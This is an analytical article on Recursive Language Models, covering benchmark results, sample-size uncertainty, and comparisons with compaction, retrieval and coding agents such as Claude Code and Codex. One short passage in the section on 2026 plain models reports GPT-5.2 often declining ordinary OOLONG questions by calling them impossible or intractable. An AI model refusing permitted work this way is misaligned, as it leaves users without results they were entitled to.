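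Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, which are mistakes such as a missing bracket that stop Python from running the code. Qwen3-Coder had far more depth 1 runs with at least one syntax error than GPT-5 did, even among runs that ended with a correct answer. A plain sub-call can't fail this way because it only returns text, but a sub-call to another RLM also has to write code, and its errors can leave the level above with a failed output.

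The risk of an error grows quickly with the number of jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that an RLM fails on 5% of its jobs. If the root model starts eight jobs and the failures are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In about a third of runs, the result for at least one piece of the input would be missing or wrong. That is acceptable for some tasks, but a count or a complete list of pairs requires every result to be right.

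The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the count covers runs at depth 1 and the losses occur at depths 2 and 3. It also doesn't account for BrowseComp-Plus, where Qwen3-Coder, the same error-prone model, improved from 44.7 to 68.0 when it could start further RLMs. Because of that gain, Qwen3-Coder's average over the four benchmarks hardly changes, from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.8 at depth 2 and 41.5 at depth 3. GPT-5's average rises from 66.8 to 70.0 and then 71.0.

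Failed calls may do less harm on BrowseComp-Plus than on OOLONG. If the root model gives several RLMs a batch of documents each, only one has to find the right article, and a failure on an irrelevant batch doesn't affect the answer. Each RLM can also search its batch with code, which a plain call can't do. On OOLONG, every batch contributes to the total, and labeling a short list of questions takes no exploration, so calling another RLM adds ways to fail without making the job easier.

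Plain sub-calls are most useful when every line needs a judgment and code can combine the results. A further level makes sense when a piece needs its own search or plan, provided the model writes reliable code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an outside reproduction, found that a second level lowered performance with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Of the four models in the two papers, only GPT-5 did better overall with the extra level.

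## Accuracy against plain models, compaction and retrieval

An RLM can answer questions about 10 million tokens of text, more than a plain model can accept. Zhang and colleagues used five tests to see whether it also works better than summarizing or searching the same text, and whether it helps when the text fits in a plain model.

### The five tests

| Test | Tasks | Input length in tokens | Scoring |
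|---|---:|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 50 | 8,000 to 1 million | Right or wrong |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 150 | 6 to 11 million | Right or wrong |
| OOLONG | 50 | 131,000 | Exact match, with partial credit for numbers |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 20 | 32,000 | F1, the overlap between two lists |
| CodeQA | 50 | 23,000 to 4.2 million | Right or wrong |

S-NIAH, short for "single needle in a haystack", comes from a set of synthetic tests called RULER. Zhang and colleagues used it only in their experiments on growing inputs.

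The BrowseComp-Plus questions are a random sample from a larger benchmark. Each question comes with 1,000 documents. Some contain the necessary evidence, and the rest were selected at random, so most probably have little to do with the question. That should make the test easier than searching the benchmark's whole collection.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built the synthetic part of OOLONG, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, from ten collections of short labeled texts, such as text messages, film reviews and news headlines. Some tasks require counting, while others concern particular users or how the labels change over time. The MIT researchers used one collection, a list of general-knowledge questions in six categories. Bertsch and colleagues had set that collection aside for validation and used eight others for their main test. Each collection has only two inputs at each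 length, with 25 tasks per input, so the 50 tasks in the RLM experiments share two texts.

For numerical answers, the OOLONG score is 0.75 to the power of the error. An answer off by one scores 0.75, and one off by ten scores 0.06. With 3,182 questions in six categories, the average category has about 530, so a count can be within 2% of the truth and still score close to zero. On a list a tenth as long, the same percentage error would put the count off by one. Some of the decline on longer OOLONG inputs therefore comes from the scoring rule. The rule is the same for every method, though, so it doesn't favor RLMs over plain models at a given length.

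Ten of the 20 OOLONG-Pairs questions require both users in a pair to meet the same condition, and five of those add a date, such as "after January 6, 2023". The other ten set different conditions for the two users, and most of them involve an exact count. For example, one user must have asked exactly one question about a description or abstract concept, while the other must have asked about both an abbreviation and an entity. A single wrong label can change a user's count from one to two and remove that user from the answer. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of listed pairs that are correct and recall R is the share of correct pairs that the model lists.

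CodeQA is part of a benchmark called LongBench-v2. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25.

### Scores at depth 1

The experiments compared RLMs with four alternatives. One was the plain model with the whole input in its context window. Two were versions of CodeAct, the agent that runs code but receives the input directly. The first had a search tool (BM25, the keyword method) only on BrowseComp-Plus, although the results table labels the whole row "+ BM25". The second could make sub-calls.

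The last alternative was compaction. In the GPT-5 experiments, the much cheaper GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries and GPT-5 gave the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found comparable results on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions when GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, but they don't report the same check for the other tests.

The table gives the RLM's scores at depth 1. An asterisk means that some or all of the inputs exceeded the model's context window.

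| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0* | 0.0* | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, CodeAct with BM25 | 22.0* | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5, CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0* | 0.0* | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5, compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, RLM | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0* | 0.0* | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeAct with BM25 | 24.0* | 12.7 | 38.0 | 0.3 |
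| Qwen3-Coder, CodeAct with sub-calls | 26.0* | 0.0* | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, compaction | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

The RLM has the highest score in every column for both models. The plain models scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input didn't fit in their context windows. The same problem lowers their scores on CodeQA, where some codebases are far larger than the window. Plain GPT-5 scored 24.0 there, no better than guessing, but it may have done well on the codebases that fit.

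Compaction is the more useful comparison on these two tests because it can process inputs of any length. With GPT-5, the RLM beats compaction by 21 points on BrowseComp-Plus but by only four on CodeQA. With Qwen3-Coder, it leads by about seven points on BrowseComp-Plus and about six on CodeQA. The 21-point lead is consistent with summaries dropping details that matter later.

The OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs inputs fit in GPT-5's window, so the plain model is the natural comparison. The compaction agent probably had little or nothing to compact, and with GPT-5 it got nearly the same scores as the plain model at nearly the same cost. On OOLONG, the RLM beats the plain model by 12 points with both GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder.

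Plain models do badly at sorting questions and counting them, mostly because they have trouble finding and adding up the relevant lines rather than labeling them. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct labels into the input, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. An RLM leaves the finding and adding to code, which counts reliably, but it still scored only 56.0 with GPT-5. OOLONG's scoring of numbers is harsh, so a few wrong labels from the sub-calls or a poor plan by the root model could account for many of the lost points.

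OOLONG-Pairs has by far the largest gain, from 0.1 to 58.0. The plain model's score is hard to interpret, because a model that listed five of the 8,515 correct pairs and then stopped would also get an F1 score of 0.1, with perfect precision but almost no recall. Near-zero scores may therefore reflect the length of the required answer as much as any failure to understand the text. CodeAct, which can assemble a list with code, reached 24.7 with GPT-5 even without sub-calls. OOLONG-Pairs is also the only test here designed by the team that developed RLMs, and its very long answers suit a method that can return a variable.

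The second version of CodeAct has code and sub-calls but reads the input in its context window, so comparing it with the RLM is meant to isolate the effect of storing the input in a variable. With GPT-5, the RLM scores 16 points higher on OOLONG and 30 points higher on OOLONG-Pairs. Some of the gap could come from CodeAct's prompt rather than the variable, because that prompt, unlike the RLM's, gives contradictory instructions about whether variables persist.

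### What "26%" means

Zhang and colleagues give 26% as the RLM's median gain over compaction with GPT-5. The figure comes from dividing one score by the other on each test:

- CodeQA: 62.0 / 58.0 = 1.07
- OOLONG: 56.0 / 46.0 = 1.22
- BrowseComp-Plus: 91.3 / 70.5 = 1.30
- OOLONG-Pairs: 58.0 / 0.1 = 580

The median of the four ratios is the average of the middle two, which is 1.26. The median is a sensible choice because the ratio on OOLONG-Pairs would push the mean to about 146, but "26%" is easily mistaken for 26 percentage points. The gains over compaction are 4, 10, 21 and 58 points, with a median of about 15.

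The same calculation for Qwen3-Coder gives a median gain of 15%, or about six points. The 26% figure applies to GPT-5 and should be quoted that way. It also depends on the ratio for OOLONG, where the compaction agent did much the same thing as a plain model.

In the paper's text, the gains over plain models on OOLONG are 28.4% for GPT-5 and 33.3% for Qwen3-Coder. Both gains are 12 points, but Qwen3-Coder's percentage is higher because it started from a lower score. The 28.4% is slightly out of date, since it comes from an RLM score of 56.5 in the paper's second version. The third version's table lists 56.0, which makes the gain 27.3%.

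### How much could be chance

Most of these tests are small. If a method has a true success rate of p, its measured rate on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50 tasks and a true rate near 50%, this is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. A method with a true rate of 50% would therefore quite often score around 43% or 57%.

The difference between two such scores is less certain than either score, with a standard error of about 10 points if the errors are independent. The 12-point gain on OOLONG would then be 1.2 standard errors. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear by chance more than a fifth of the time. The four-point lead over compaction on CodeQA is two questions out of 50, too few to be evidence of a difference.

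This estimate is too pessimistic in one way, because all the methods attempted the same tasks. The comparison should therefore rest on the tasks that only one of the two methods solved. Suppose, treating each answer as right or wrong, that the RLM solved six tasks the other method missed and missed none that it solved. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If the RLM gained 12 tasks and lost six, the scores would be the same, but luck would produce such a split about 24% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that RLMs generally solved the tasks that other methods solved and some more, especially with GPT-5, which suggests the results are closer to the first case.

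Sharing two texts across the tasks has the opposite effect, because 50 tasks about two lists provide less evidence about lists in general than 50 tasks about 50 lists would. If one list contained many borderline questions, it would lower the scores on up to half of the tasks.

BrowseComp-Plus gives the most reliable result. It has 150 questions, and the RLM leads compaction by 21 points, nearly five standard errors. (The scores of 70.5 for compaction and 51.0 for BM25 don't fit 150 right-or-wrong answers but do fit 149, so one run probably dropped out, which makes no practical difference.) Sampling error isn't a serious worry for the gain on OOLONG-Pairs either, despite its 20 questions, because GPT-5 alone scored close to zero throughout.

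### What happens as the input grows

Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5, alone and as an RLM, on S-NIAH, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs at lengths from 8,192 to 1,048,576 tokens. As the inputs grew, the plain model's scores fell faster on the denser tasks. The RLM's scores fell more slowly, and it could process inputs longer than 272,000 tokens, the limit for plain GPT-5.

On the shortest inputs, plain GPT-5 did better. The RLM was consistently ahead only beyond 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words. Below that length, there is little for an RLM to improve. In tests by Bertsch and colleagues, which cover more of OOLONG's collections, GPT-5 alone scored 86 at 8,000 tokens, 76 at 32,000 and 46 at 128,000. An RLM can also fail in ways that a plain model doesn't, so for a text of a few pages it makes more sense to give the model the text directly.

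The crossing point at 16,384 tokens is specific to GPT-5 and these tasks. It should occur at longer inputs for a model with less context rot. Simple needle searches may have no useful crossing point within the context window, because the plain model already succeeds at them.

The blog post of October 2025 reported a larger gain. On OOLONG, an RLM with GPT-5-mini gave more than twice as many correct answers as plain GPT-5, a larger and more expensive model. In the paper, an RLM with GPT-5 as the root model scores only 1.3 times as high as plain GPT-5. The paper's figure is the better guide to the size of the effect.

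The other October experiment used 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions and varied the number of documents from 10 to 1,000. Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with GPT-5 reading all the documents, GPT-5 reading documents picked out by a single BM25 search, and ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and BM25 searches. At 100 documents and more, only the RLM and the ReAct agent still did reasonably well. Both can search again after seeing the first results. GPT-5's performance clearly declined with the single search, even though that search kept the input short.

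With 1,000 documents, the RLM answered all 20 questions correctly, and a version without sub-calls answered 90% correctly. On the later set of 150 questions, the RLM scored 91.3%. A method that is right 91.3% of the time has about a 16% chance of getting 20 out of 20, so the earlier perfect score is weak evidence of perfect accuracy.

The abstract of the paper's second version said RLMs could handle inputs "up to two orders of magnitude beyond model context windows", which means up to 100 times as long. The third version changed this to more than one order of magnitude, or more than 10 times. The longest inputs had 11 million tokens, about 40 times the 272,000 that GPT-5 accepts. The ratio does exceed 100 for Qwen3-8B, a small model that ran with a window of about 32,000 tokens, but an RLM built on that model without special training answered just 2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. For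 GPT-6 Astra, which accepts 922,000 input tokens, the ratio is only about 12.

### Retrieval with more than keywords

The main results compare the RLM with one retrieval method, BM25, on one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. With GPT-5, the RLM scored 91.3 and CodeAct with BM25 scored 51.0. BM25 is a weak baseline on this benchmark because the questions describe things, such as the stew dinengdeng, without naming them.

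*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, measures how weak BM25 is by comparing it with embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With the whole question as the query, BM25's first five results contained 1.4% of the documents that hold the answers, while those from Qwen3-Embed-8B, an embedding model from Alibaba, contained 18.5%. The first 100 results contained 6.1% for BM25 and 55.8% for Qwen3-Embed-8B.

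Those figures come from searches of the benchmark's full collection. BM25 must have done far better in the RLM experiments, where it had only 1,000 documents to search and the agent could choose its own search words, because otherwise the agent could hardly have answered half of the questions. An embedding model would probably still have raised the agent's score. Better retrievers have also appeared since. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), a study of agents that search over many turns, uses BM25, a Qwen3 embedding model and AgentIR-4B on BrowseComp-Plus. AgentIR-4B takes in the agent's current reasoning as well as its query.

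A poor search method can't explain the whole 40-point gap, however, because the RLM has no embedding model either and scored 88.0 even without sub-calls. Keyword searches can evidently find the right documents in a collection of this size if the model can keep searching. These results don't show how much of the RLM's lead would remain against an agent with equally free access to the documents and a good embedding model.

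The case against retrieval is stronger on information-dense tasks. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a BM25 search tool and code to answer questions about transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, such as how many spells the characters cast. This agent, which could take up to five steps, scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 did when it read one or two transcripts in full.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly compared an RLM with search by meaning in *LongHarness Bench*. Their search agent, a form of ReAct, could look up passages with an embedding model and read whole documents. They used GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on four new tasks and on samples of two older benchmarks. Nearly all the inputs were between 90,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the plain model could read them in full.

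| Task | GPT-5.6-sol alone | RLM | Search by meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find the 5 people out of 160 who meet every condition | 58 | 44 | 32 |
| Find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the rest | 44 | 92 | 6 |
| Trace a program through 320 records | 94 | 76 | 82 |
| Find 5 pairs of equivalent programs among 200 | 44 | 2 | 52 |
| OOLONG | 64 | 78 | 70 |
| LongBench-v2 | 62 | 62 | 68 |

On the four new tasks, the RLM averages 53.5 and the search agent 43.0, but results differ greatly between tasks. In one task, a contradictory memo looks normal until someone combines facts from two other memos, such as who teaches a course and when that teacher works. Search by meaning finds memos on the same subject, but it often misses some of the facts needed to spot the contradiction, and it doesn't check every claim. The RLM goes through the whole collection, and it found the exact set of 15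 memos in 92% of cases.

The program task reverses this. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and each correct program has near copies that behave slightly differently. Searching for programs similar to a given one produces a short list of candidates. The RLM instead used its sub-calls to identify each program's purpose and sort the programs into broad groups, which left far too many pairs to compare. Unlike OOLONG-Pairs, this task requires judging the pairs themselves, and the RLM scored 2%.

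Pham and colleagues also capped each run at 3 million tokens, counting everything the models read and wrote. Since an RLM spreads its work over many calls, the cap may have cut some of its runs short. The researchers gave credit only for a completely correct set, so finding only 14 of 15 memos counted as a failure.

### Plain models in 2026

GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder date from 2025, and newer models might have made the whole comparison obsolete. Needle tests left little room for improvement, but the plain models that researchers tested on OOLONG in 2026 still fell well short.

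Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 the full text of RULER and OOLONG tasks. On RULER, its score stayed between 93 and 95 out of 100 from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. On OOLONG, it fell from 72 at 10,000 tokens to 60 at 40,000 and 54 at 80,000, and was 48 at 320,000. Random guessing would have scored about 16 to 23. Each OOLONG score is based on 30 questions and could be off by about nine points, but the overall decline is clear and begins long before the model's million-token window is close to full.

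Progress between models has also been uneven. The updated leaderboard by Bertsch and colleagues gives these scores for OOLONG's synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens:

| Model alone | Score |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.1 |

GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5 because it often declined to try, calling the task impossible or intractable. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned at such length that it hit its output limit and returned nothing on 45% of the questions at 256,000 tokens. Both failures are somewhat different from misreading the text, and an RLM may avoid them because each sub-call receives a short list.

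On Pham and colleagues' OOLONG sample, GPT-5.6-sol scored 64% on its own and 78% as an RLM. This 14-point gain is close to the 12 points that GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder gained in the MIT experiments. Each result is based on 50 tasks, so any one of them could be partly luck. Three similar gains, one of them from a separate group using a newer model, are considerably more convincing.

Outside OOLONG, the benefit of RLMs for a strong model is doubtful when the text fits in its window. In the same study, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 60.0 on the four new tasks when it simply read the input and 53.5 as an RLM. On LongBench-v2 the two methods were level. Weaker models tended to gain more. On the new tasks, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, rose from 9.5 alone to 27.0 as an RLM, and the small Qwen3.8-27B rose from zero to 7.5. But Gemini 3.8 Flash rose only from 10.0 to 10.5, and did twice as well with search by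 meaning.

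## Coding agents that keep the input in files

A coding agent can write and run programs, while a search agent can only look up passages. Given a folder of documents, a coding agent can use Python to search them, split them up and count things in them without loading the whole collection into its context window. The most serious objection to RLMs is that products like Claude Code already do the same thing.

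### How coding agents handle long files

Most popular coding agents run the same basic loop. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses OpenAI's Codex as its main example and finds the same loop in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode. The model calls a tool, such as a text search or a Python script. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the context window, and the model decides what to do next. When the window fills, the scaffold compacts the history.

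A file takes up no room in the context window until the agent reads from it, so it can do the same job as an RLM's `context` variable. But the user has to put the text in the file. If someone pastes a long report into the prompt, all of it goes into the context window, whereas an RLM automatically stores it in the variable. A few lines of ordinary software could remove this difference by saving every long prompt to a file.

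An RLM's delegation is harder for coding agents to match. Claude Code can give tasks to sub-agents, each with its own context window. Ordinarily, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude decides turn by turn what to delegate, hands out a few tasks at a time and receives every result in its own context window. This works for five tasks but not for 3,000, which an RLM can handle with a loop.

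Zhang and colleagues also argue that coding agents use files only as a source of snippets, which fill the context window until the agent has to compact them. The snippets that an RLM's root model reads also accumulate in its history, so it has an advantage only when it can leave the reading to sub-calls.

### The comparison in the paper's third version

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenCode and Claude Code both with the whole input in the first prompt and with the input in a file, an arrangement known as offloading. The table compares the results with those of the RLM at depth 1.

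| System | Model | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode, input in prompt | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in file | GPT-5 | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM | GPT-5 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OpenCode, input in prompt | Qwen3-Coder | 12.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode, input in file | Qwen3-Coder | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
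| RLM | Qwen3-Coder | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Claude Code, input in prompt | Opus 4.1 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, input in file | Opus 4.1 | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

Putting the input in a file greatly improves scores on BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents are far too long for any of these models' context windows. OpenCode with GPT-5 goes from zero to 94.0, the paper's highest score on that test. This supports the paper's argument for keeping long inputs outside the context window, but it also shows that doing so doesn't require an RLM.

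With GPT-5, OpenCode and the RLM score nearly the same on three of the four tests and differ clearly only on OOLONG-Pairs. OpenCode leads by four questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus and one out of 50 on CodeQA, while the RLM leads by two tasks out of 50 on OOLONG.

In the paper's abstract, the RLM has a median gain of 13% over Claude Code. But the RLM ran on GPT-5 and Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.1, so that figure mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the model. OpenCode is the fairer comparison because it also ran on GPT-5. The same calculation for OpenCode with the input in a file gives ratios of 0.97, 0.97, 1.08 and 12.1. The median gain is then about 2%, so the abstract's figure alone exaggerates the RLM's lead over coding agents.

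With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM scored much higher than OpenCode on CodeQA and OOLONG but lower on BrowseComp-Plus. It no longer trailed on BrowseComp-Plus when it could use a second level of calls, which raised its score there to 68.0. Moving the text to a file lowered OpenCode's OOLONG score with this model from 36.0 to 24.0. Offloading can lower a score when it leads the model to use crude keyword rules instead of reading the text, as GPT-5 did in an RLM without sub-calls.

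Both agents have changed since the experiments, which used Claude Code 2.0.0 and a version of OpenCode from early 2026 or earlier. Claude Code 2.0.0 came out in 2025, around the same time as GPT-5.

### Why the agents failed on the pair questions

Sub-calls don't account for the whole gap on OOLONG-Pairs, because the RLM without them still scored 43.9 with GPT-5, about nine times as much as OpenCode. OpenCode doesn't seem to have been worse at sorting the questions, since it beat that version of the RLM 52.0 to 36.0 on ordinary OOLONG.

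The length of the answer is a more likely explanation. An RLM can return a variable containing thousands of pairs, while a coding agent normally ends with a message that the model has to write out. For a question with 8,515 correct pairs, a system that correctly listed only about 210 of them and nothing else would score 4.8, which is OpenCode's average.

If this is right, telling the agent to save its answer in a file, and scoring that file, might have closed much of the gap. The rest of the RLM's lead, from 43.9 without sub-calls to 58.0 with them, would be a better estimate of how much calling models from code contributes. Being able to return a variable helps anyone who needs a very long, exact output, but that ability would be easy to add to a coding agent.

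### An independent comparison

The coding agent did better than the RLM in the best outside test so far. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex, running on GPT-5, with an RLM and several other methods. The Duke University team put each long document in a text file and gave Codex only the path and the question. They set up the RLM as the MIT paper describes and used about 200 tasks from each benchmark.

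| Benchmark | Average input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | RLM | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Oolong-Synthetic | 536,000 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| Oolong-Real | 385,000 | 22.5 | 23.1 | 33.7 |
| LongBench-v2 | 188,000 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 61.5 |

Oolong-Real consists of questions about the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. When run on its own, GPT-5 read inputs longer than 200,000 tokens in overlapping sections and then combined its answers, so it also had some help from a scaffold.

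Codex beat the RLM on all three benchmarks, by almost 11 points on Oolong-Real and about seven on each of the other two. With 200 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly five points, so the lead on Oolong-Real is fairly solid and the other two are less so. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions answered from Wikipedia, the two scored about the same, at 56.0 and 55.3.

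The choice of models probably favors Codex, which used GPT-5 for everything. In the MIT experiments, the RLM's sub-calls go to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and Cao and colleagues say they followed those settings exactly. The RLM might have done better with GPT-5 sub-calls on tasks where the sub-calls read most of the input.

One Oolong task gives 1,772 pairs of sentences and asks which user wrote the most "contradiction" entries, the pairs in which one sentence contradicts the other. Codex wrote a script to look for words like "no", "not" and "never" instead of reading the pairs. It checked the results, added patterns for mismatched quantities, such as "only one", and answered with user 23934. It's hard to be confident in an answer that comes from matching patterns.

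Keyword rules like this one did badly in the MIT experiments. This one may have worked better because many of the questions can be answered without an exact count. A rule that misses a third of the contradictions can still identify the right user if it misses them evenly across users, but its count would be wrong. Fewer than a third of the Oolong-Synthetic tasks in the sample ask for a number.

### Searching 100,000 documents

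Cao and colleagues ran BrowseComp-Plus on the benchmark's full collection of 100,000 documents, or about 750 million tokens, while the MIT experiments used 1,000 documents per question. They did not test the RLM on this benchmark because running it on the whole collection would have taken too long. Codex answered 88.5% of the questions correctly using only ordinary file searches.

That result helps show how an agent that searches freely compares with a good embedding model, a question the MIT experiments left open. A ReAct agent that searched with Google's Gemini embeddings scored 72.5%, well below Codex. Adding the same embeddings to Codex lowered its score to 84.0%, and adding BM25 lowered it to 78.5%. With a search tool available, Codex ran about eight or ten searches of its own per question instead of fifteen. Cao and colleagues suspect that it relied on the tool's imperfect rankings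 and missed documents it would otherwise have found. However, it is uncertain whether embeddings hurt Codex, because it scored one point higher with them on a subset of 100 questions.

The researchers used the same subset to test whether the way the text is stored matters. Codex scored 89% when each document was a separate file in a folder and 83% when all the documents were in one large file. With separate files, it searched less, and it more often extracted particular lines from a document it had found. A six-point difference on 100 questions is weak evidence, but a benefit from folders is plausible because coding agents train on software projects, which consist of many files in folders. An RLM's single variable is closer to the one large file, though it can hold the documents as a list.

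### Agents that launch other agents from code

By mid-2026, coding agents were gaining the ability to launch sub-agents from code, which Zhang and colleagues considered the most important ability missing from such agents. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script to launch any number of sub-agents in parallel. Each sub-agent can read files, run code, search the web and launch further sub-agents, down to a default limit of three levels. The sub-agents write their results to a shared file, and a script combines them.

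On 199 tasks from Oolong-Synthetic, this system scored 81.4 with GPT-5, compared with 71.8 for Codex and 64.4 for the RLM in the Duke study. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 89.8. Changing the model therefore added 8.4 points, nearly as much as the 9.6 points the new design had added over Codex.

Lumer and colleagues at PwC attribute the gain to giving every sub-agent a full set of tools, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those tools. They took the scores for Codex and the RLM from the Duke study, and they didn't test their own agent with simpler sub-agents. They also wrongly describe RLMs as unable to run code. The root model runs code throughout, and at depth 2 or more its sub-calls can too. Their system is better understood as a deep RLM with access to files and the web, using GPT-5 at every level.

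The system also scored lower on long inputs than its overall average. With GPT-5, it scored above 86 at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but averaged about 66 from 131,000 to 4 million tokens. Lumer and colleagues compare the score at each length with Codex's overall score of 71.8, which includes the easy short inputs. Without Codex's scores at each length, readers can't tell how much of the ten-point gain comes from long inputs.

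Anthropic added a similar design, called "dynamic workflows", to its commercial product Claude Code in late May 2026, according to the company's *A harness for every task* (2026). Claude writes a JavaScript program that can launch dozens or hundreds of sub-agents in a run. In one of Anthropic's examples, a first sub-agent lists the files in part of a project, and the program then starts another sub-agent for each file to look for missing security checks. The results stay in the program's variables, and only the final answer enters Claude's context window.

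This is very close to what the MIT paper calls symbolic recursion, and it removes the main technical difference between Claude Code and an RLM. Some smaller differences remain. The workers are complete agents, which is more than a job like labeling a list of questions requires. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* cautions that workflows use considerably more of a customer's allowance than a typical session. An RLM's root model also sees some output after each block of code and can change its plan, whereas a workflow runs as a script, though Claude can write a second workflow after seeing the result of the first.

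The MIT and Duke comparisons both used versions of Claude Code older than this feature, so their results are weak evidence of how an RLM would compare with the current version, particularly on tasks that require thousands of separate judgments.

### Is the method new?

Readers questioned the novelty of RLMs as soon as the blog post appeared. In the Hacker News discussion *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, one commenter called the idea "old news", and another said it was "not much different" from agents calling other agents. A third found the name "a little disingenuous" because the first experiments allowed only one level of calls. The paper's third version includes results for up to three levels, though one level is still the default.

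The individual parts already existed. CodeAct let a model work by writing and running Python. MemGPT (2023) kept information in an external store and moved it in and out of the context window, much as an operating system does between disk and memory. ViperGPT (2023) had a model write Python programs to answer questions about images. THREAD let a model hand parts of a task to further model calls, and DisCIPL had a model write a program containing such calls. In Context Folding, which came out in the same month as the MIT blog post, a model branches off to work on part of a task and keeps only a summary of the branch when it returns.

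Zhang and colleagues reply that none of these systems combines the parts the way an RLM does. THREAD, ViperGPT and Context Folding divide up tasks, but the input still has to fit into the model's context window. DisCIPL writes its whole program in one step, so it can't correct the program based on the results of running it. MemGPT and similar systems build a particular memory structure into the scaffold, while an RLM lets the model choose what to store and how.

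The reply is convincing for most of the list. An RLM keeps the input outside the context window, launches model calls from code, and lets the model revise that code as it goes, and each of those systems lacks at least one of these features. The reply is less convincing for MemGPT, which also works with more text than fits in the window. An RLM differs from MemGPT in that it can use a loop to send all of that text through model calls, instead of bringing back a little at a time.

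The critics have a better case with coding agents. In late 2025, a programmer could already put a long text in a file and ask Claude Code about it. With the text in a file, OpenCode did about as well as an RLM on three of the paper's four tests. An agent with a command line could also write a script to call a language model, if it had access to one. The MIT paper's contribution was to make this the standard way of handling any long prompt, and to measure when it helps.

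### Letting the model edit its own context

An RLM keeps the input out of the context window, but the root model's history still grows with every turn. Several projects from 2026 address this problem, which matters most for agents that work for hours.

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, let the model rewrite everything in its context. An ordinary model can only add to it:

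cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ f(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the context at turn t, f(cₜ) is what the model writes and ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. In a context language model (CLM), the rule is

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ)

so the next context can be anything the model chooses to make of the present one. In practice, the scaffold copies the context into a file. The model edits that file with ordinary commands, and the changes take effect on the next turn. In one run, a model in charge of several sub-agents kept a scoreboard of their progress in its context and updated it 163 times, while the context stayed at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

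Shao and colleagues, a team mainly from the University of Washington and Meta, included an RLM among their baselines. On BrowseComp-Plus, with the open model Qwen3.6-27B and a limit of 32,000 tokens, the CLM answered 59.4% of the questions correctly. Codex-style automatic summarizing came second with about 53%, and MEM1, a method that rewrites its notes on every turn, came third. The RLM finished behind all three.

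Despite the shared name, this task differs from the one in the MIT paper. The model has to find documents in the full collection with a search tool, which returns ten short excerpts at a time. The RLM doesn't receive a long prompt at the start that it can store in a variable. Instead, the record of earlier searches fills the context window. Unlike an RLM, a CLM can prune this record.

The other comparison's design is even less favorable to RLMs. ContextBench, a set of four artificial tasks by the same team, delivers its data in a series of messages that go directly into the context. No method may divert them, so an RLM can't use its main feature. The tests also give no credit for answers that exist only in files. None of the older methods performed perfectly, which is fair evidence that they have trouble tidying up a live context, but it isn't evidence about how well they read long documents.

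Shao and colleagues call the two methods complementary. An RLM could keep a large input outside the context window until the model needs it, and a CLM could remove what it no longer needs.

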